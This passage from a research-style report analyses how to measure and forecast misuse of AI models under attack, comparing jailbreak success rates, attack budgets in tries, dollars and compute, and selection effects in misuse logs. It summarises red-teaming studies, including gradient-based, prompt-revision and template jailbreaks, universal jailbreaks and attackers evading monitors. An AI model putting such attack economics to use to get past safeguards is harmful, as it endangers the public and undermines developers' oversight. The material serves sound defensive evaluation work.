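Such a check would need more than logs, because several kinds of selection would distort the result. The most important is that attackers choose which model to attack. Suppose that 10% of the people who try to misuse a well-defended model succeed within their budget, compared with 50% for a poorly defended model, and that both rates exactly match the models' test scores. The table shows the results 1,000 attackers would produce under three ways of choosing between the models.

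| Where attackers go | Successes, well-defended model | Successes, poorly defended model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to each model | 50 | 250 |
| 900 to the poorly defended one | 10 | 450 |
| 900 to the well-defended one, for its better answers | 90 | 50 |

In the second row, the difference in misuse is nine times larger than expected from the scores. In the third row, the ranking is reversed even though the scores are perfect. Counting successes per attacker instead of in total would fix this, but the company would have to identify everyone who tried and failed. Many refused requests are innocent, so the number of real attackers is uncertain.

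Misuse logs are also incomplete because a company sees only the misuse that its monitors catch, and successful attackers often avoid detection. The phishing logs, for example, left out pages that fooled the detector completely. A model with better monitoring would show more misuse in its logs than one with worse monitoring, even if people misused both equally.

Developers also act on their scores. A developer that finds an easy jailbreak before release will usually fix it, so the score applies to a version that was never released. If the developer can't fix it, it may not release the model, and the riskiest models will be missing from the comparison. After release, bans stop some attackers before they use up their budget, and each new safeguard changes the system that the score was meant to describe.

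Participants in competitions and bounties don't face a real attacker's risks, and they know what counts as success. Someone with a harmful purpose may be less skilled but more persistent.

A company could avoid some of these problems by running two versions of its safeguards at once and randomly assigning users to them. Attackers would not choose their version, and the same monitors would watch both, so the company could see whether the version with the better ASR@k or the longer expert time also had less misuse. This would be the fairest comparison available between a budgeted score and what real attackers achieve, but it would lose its value if attackers with several accounts noticed the difference and moved to the easier version.

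## Choosing the tail level or the attack budget

Every intermediate measure requires choosing a number, such as a quantile, the q of a norm, a tolerated share of failures or a count of tries. The mean and the maximum have an advantage in forecasting because they have no such number for a researcher to adjust until the measure matches past failures.

### Numbers chosen after the failures

In the earlier example of two success curves that cross, model A was safer at 100 attempts and model B at 1,000. A researcher who picks the budget after seeing which model suffered more misuse can always report a correct prediction, using ASR@1,000 if it was A and ASR@100 if it was B.

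Suppose a researcher compares five models under 20 settings, none of which is related to real failures. Five models have 120 possible orders, and five of those have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the true order, so a single setting reaches 0.9 by chance about 4% of the time. If the 20 settings gave independent rankings, at least one would reach 0.9 about 57% of the time. Neighbouring budgets give similar rankings, which lowers that figure, but the researcher can usually vary the judge and the set of requests as well.

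Fixing the forecast in advance brings the chance back to 4%. The researcher has to fix everything that could change the result, including the judge, the requests, the outcome and the error measure, as Williams and colleagues did when they registered forecasts before a release. If the failures are already known, the next best option is to choose the tail level or attack budget on older models and check it on newer ones.

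Cost estimates have the same problem. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that an Anthropic model searched the OpenBSD operating system for security flaws. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and turned up one critical flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the critical flaw cost under $50, but that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Someone who wanted that particular flaw would have needed to budget for the whole search, while any of, say, 40 findings would have cost about $500 each.

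Some metrics include a constant that must be chosen, and the choice can change which model looks safer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to attacks that need more steps. The maximum deduction, c, is set at 0.2, so a successful attack scores between 0.8 and 1. Suppose attacks on one model succeed on 60% of requests immediately, and attacks on another succeed on 70% but only at the last permitted step. With c at 0.2, the models score 0.60 and 0.56, so the second looks safer. With c at 0.1, they score 0.60 and 0.63, so the first looks safer.

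### The volume of use

A service with a million uses a week will see, on average, one use a week from the riskiest millionth of its traffic, so the one-in-a-million quantile is a natural level to forecast. Over a year the same service has about 52 million uses, and the corresponding level is one in 52 million. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that no use in the year will be riskier than the forecast level needs to forecast the quantile at about one in a billion. The choice of quantile therefore depends on the volume of use, the period, and the chance of exceeding the forecast level that the operator will accept.

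The operator also has to decide which uses to count. Suppose a failure can occur only in answers to medical questions, which make up 1% of a million weekly uses. One use a week is then one in a million uses overall, or one in 10,000 medical questions. A tester can sample 10,000 medical questions directly, but would usually have to extrapolate from the tail to reach the one-in-a-million level.

This method is useful when failures vary in severity and the operator wants to know how bad the week's worst response will be. To forecast the number of failures, the operator needs only the mean failure rate and the number of responses.

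### What a success is worth to the attacker

For failures under attack, the number can come from the attacker's costs and gains. If a try costs $0.05 and succeeds once in 2,000 times, a success costs

$0.05 ÷ (1/2,000) = $100

on average, and the attack pays only if a success is worth more than that. Reuse lowers the bar. If the attacker can use the same success 1,000 times, each use has to be worth only $0.10. Bans raise it: if the platform closes an account after every 50 tries and a new one costs $5, each try costs $0.15 and a success costs $300.

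This calculation shows whether the attack pays, but not how many tries the attacker will make. An attacker who knew that the chance was 1 in 2,000, and valued a success at $150, should keep trying until one worked. Real attackers don't know the chance, and every failure is a sign that it is low. Suppose that it varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, as Feng and colleagues assumed, with α = 0.3 and β = 1.2. The first try then succeeds 20% of the time on average. After k failures on one request, the expected chance for the next try is α/(α + β + k). An attacker who knows this distribution should stop when that chance, multiplied by the value V of a success, drops below the price c of a try:

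k ≈ αV/c − (α + β)

| Value of a success | Tries before giving up, at $0.05 each | Requests broken by then |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | about 60 | 72% |
| $100 | about 600 | 86% |
| $1,000 | about 6,000 | 93% |

In this example the tester needs only a rough idea of what a success is worth, because a tenfold error changes the forecast by 7 to 14 points. A budget of k random tries also sets a tail level, since the worst outcome they find is, on average, no worse than the mean of the worst 1/k of outcomes. The budget doesn't determine q, which a tester can set only by fitting it to data.

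The assumed search strategy also affects the price. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* models an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, then tests only the promising ones on about a hundred. The median cost over five domains is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the eight-request check, the costs rise to $925 and about $3,300. FAR.AI also varied the other settings, which changed the dollar figures several-fold but never changed the ranking of the models. This is a good way to report a measure with free parameters, because readers can see which conclusions depend on them.

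Expertise makes a larger difference than most of those settings. Expert-guided candidates were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as randomly assembled ones against Grok 4.5, and 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An expert would therefore need to test far fewer candidates to find one, not counting the time it takes to become an expert.

A single budget also hides how much attackers differ. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, replace it with a distribution. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many such attempts occur each year, how long novices will persist, and how the chance of success grows with time when the model has no safeguards. Paid testers then measure how much time the safeguards add. The forecast is

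expected yearly harm = attempts × harm per success × average chance of success

where the average is over the time that different attackers are willing to spend.

Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt a year, and 30 days of work with an unprotected model gives a 20% chance of success. If 60 of them would persist for 30 days, about 12 succeed. If safeguards add 60 days and only 10 would persist for 90, about 2 succeed. A universal jailbreak that anyone can download removes the extra 60 days, and the forecast returns to about 12.

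Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The distribution of persistence is the hardest part to check, because it comes from expert judgement about people nobody has surveyed.

### Computing operations and the work factor

The number of tries is a poor measure of an attack budget when some tries take far more computation than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses. One pass of text through a model takes roughly 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations. The total covers passes through the target, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. A risk–compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations per request.

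They tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from a second collection. The three attacks were a gradient-based search that needs the model's weights, an attack in which another language model revises the prompt, and a set of ready-made templates. Each attack had at most ten queries per request. The next table gives the results for one version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training.

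| Attack | Requests broken within ten queries | Operations per request to break half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | 52% | 521 trillion |
| Revised prompts | 75% | 80 trillion |
| Templates | 67% | 41 trillion |

Measured by queries, revising prompts is the strongest attack. Measured by computation, the templates reach half of the requests for about half the effort.

The unit used to measure the attack budget can also change how models rank. Within ten queries, templates broke 90% of requests to the final version of Tulu 3 and 86% to Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. But breaking half the requests took slightly more computation for Tulu 3 (26 trillion operations against 21 trillion). The choice of attack often matters more than the unit. Extra safety training cut the success rate of revised prompts against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75%, but raised that of the gradient-based search from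 36% to 67%. Against revised prompts, the ordinary version was safer at low computing budgets and the safety-trained version was safer at higher ones.

The absolute operation counts need caution. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which takes about 32 trillion operations by the formula. An 8-billion-parameter target takes only about 4 trillion to write its answer. The judge therefore accounts for nearly 90% of the operations counted for a template try, although an attacker who reads the answers doesn't need one. Without the judge, a gradient-based try would take about fifty times as many operations as a template try, instead of about seven times. The reported totals are also lower than the formula implies. For the first version of Tulu 3, the templates supposedly broke half of the requests with 9.2 trillion operations, which is less than the formula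 gives for a single try. The reported ratio between the two attacks on that version (6.4) does fit the formula, so the comparisons look more reliable than the totals.

Ehghaghi and colleagues take the idea from classical computer security, where the work factor is the computing effort an adversary must spend to break a system. A defender only has to make a break take more effort than it is worth. The analogy with encryption is imperfect. Trying every 128-bit key takes up to 2^128 tries, and cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts in the main ciphers. For a language model, the measured work factor is the effort required by the easiest attack tried so far, so it is an upper bound on the true one. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no attacks that adapt to a model's defences, which would probably succeed with less effort.

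A jailbreak may also work on many requests and models, whereas an encryption key opens only the messages locked with it. Counting operations per request doesn't account for this reuse. In another test, prompts that an attack program had prepared on one open model succeeded on 15% of requests to another, so an attacker can do some of the heavy computation once and reuse the result.

### Fitting the number to past incidents

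A developer with deployment logs from earlier models can look for the budget or tail level at which test scores best match the failure rates in those logs. This requires several models, because with only one, an attack success curve that rises smoothly will usually match the observed rate at some number of tries, so the match isn't evidence that the budget is right.

Other errors in the data also affect the fitted budget. For the Beta distribution above, ASR@1 is 20% and ASR@4 is 40%. If attackers typically make four tries but the company's monitors catch only half of the successes, the logged rate is 20%, and the best-fitting budget is one try. That budget may still forecast the logged rate for the next model if attackers and monitors stay the same. But it doesn't measure how persistent attackers are, and its forecasts would be wrong as soon as the monitors improved.

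Incidents are a worse basis than monitored rates, because there are few of them and the worst ones have usually led the developer to change its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues instead have testers keep searching for jailbreaks after release, with access to those sold on black markets and shared on social media. This directly measures how hard attacks currently are, although it can't cover everything that attackers know.

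### How the numbers go out of date

A quantile based on volume changes only as fast as usage does. If usage doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and the weekly level moves from one in a million to one in ten million. That move raises the forecast for the riskiest query from 26% to 40% on the straight line in the earlier example of rare failures.

Economic budgets can go out of date much faster. If the price of an attempt falls tenfold, a success that used to cost $100 costs $10, and about ten times as many attempts are worthwhile. Better tools have the same effect by making each attempt more likely to succeed. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding security flaws than at exploiting them. In one test on Firefox flaws, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues reported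 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview on the same test. If the two models made similar numbers of attempts at a similar price, the cost of a success fell about 90-fold.

That test concerned ordinary software, not an AI system's safeguards, and Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Attackers' budgets depend on the tools they can get, which may lag behind the best ones.

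Panfilov and colleagues give a way to estimate how jailbreak success changes as attackers get better models while a released model stays the same. For a target that scores 62% on their exam and an attacker with 25 tries, their formula gives a success rate of 9% if the attacker scores 40% and 68% if it scores 80%, although no attacker in their data scored that high. They conclude that developers should retest deployed models regularly as new models come out.

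Unlike a dollar cost, a count of computing operations doesn't change when hardware gets cheaper, but it becomes outdated when someone finds a more efficient attack. A fitted budget can lose its meaning after any change in the attackers, the monitors or the safeguards.

A tester who wants forecasts fixed in advance can deal with this by registering a rule instead of a number. The rule might be to divide the value of a success by the current price of a try, looking up that price on a set date each month. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to decide how often to check. They simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example parameters, risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold, so a developer that could respond within one month would be in time. A monthly check would be too slow for a harm that took only days to carry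 out.

### When the right number is an extreme

The mean is the right choice for frequent, minor errors. If each wrong answer costs a company $0.10 in support, a million uses with a 2% error rate cost $2,000, however the errors are spread. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes would make the forecast worse. This no longer holds when the same people repeatedly get wrong answers. A customer who gets one wrong answer in 50 may tolerate it, but one who gets only wrong answers will leave, so the cost is no longer proportional to the number of errors.

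The worst case is the right choice when one success does all the damage or when anyone can copy a successful attack for free. If 10,000 people shared the cost of a $14,000 universal jailbreak, each would pay $1.40, and if the finder published it, the others would pay nothing. A single attacker's budget then barely affects how many people succeed. That number depends instead on whether a jailbreak exists within the combined reach of everyone looking for one, and on how long it works before the developer blocks it. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets once their price falls to what a novice might pay.

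The choice also depends on how long the harm takes to cause. If it takes months of work with the model, a developer can notice the new attack and respond, so a budget measured in hours or dollars is useful. If it takes only a few requests, there is no time to respond, and even one successful attack is unacceptable. Every model will probably fail a worst-case test, as every system did in the UK AI Security Institute's search for universal jailbreaks, but a developer can still learn from that result that safeguards alone don't justify giving everyone access to the dangerous ability.
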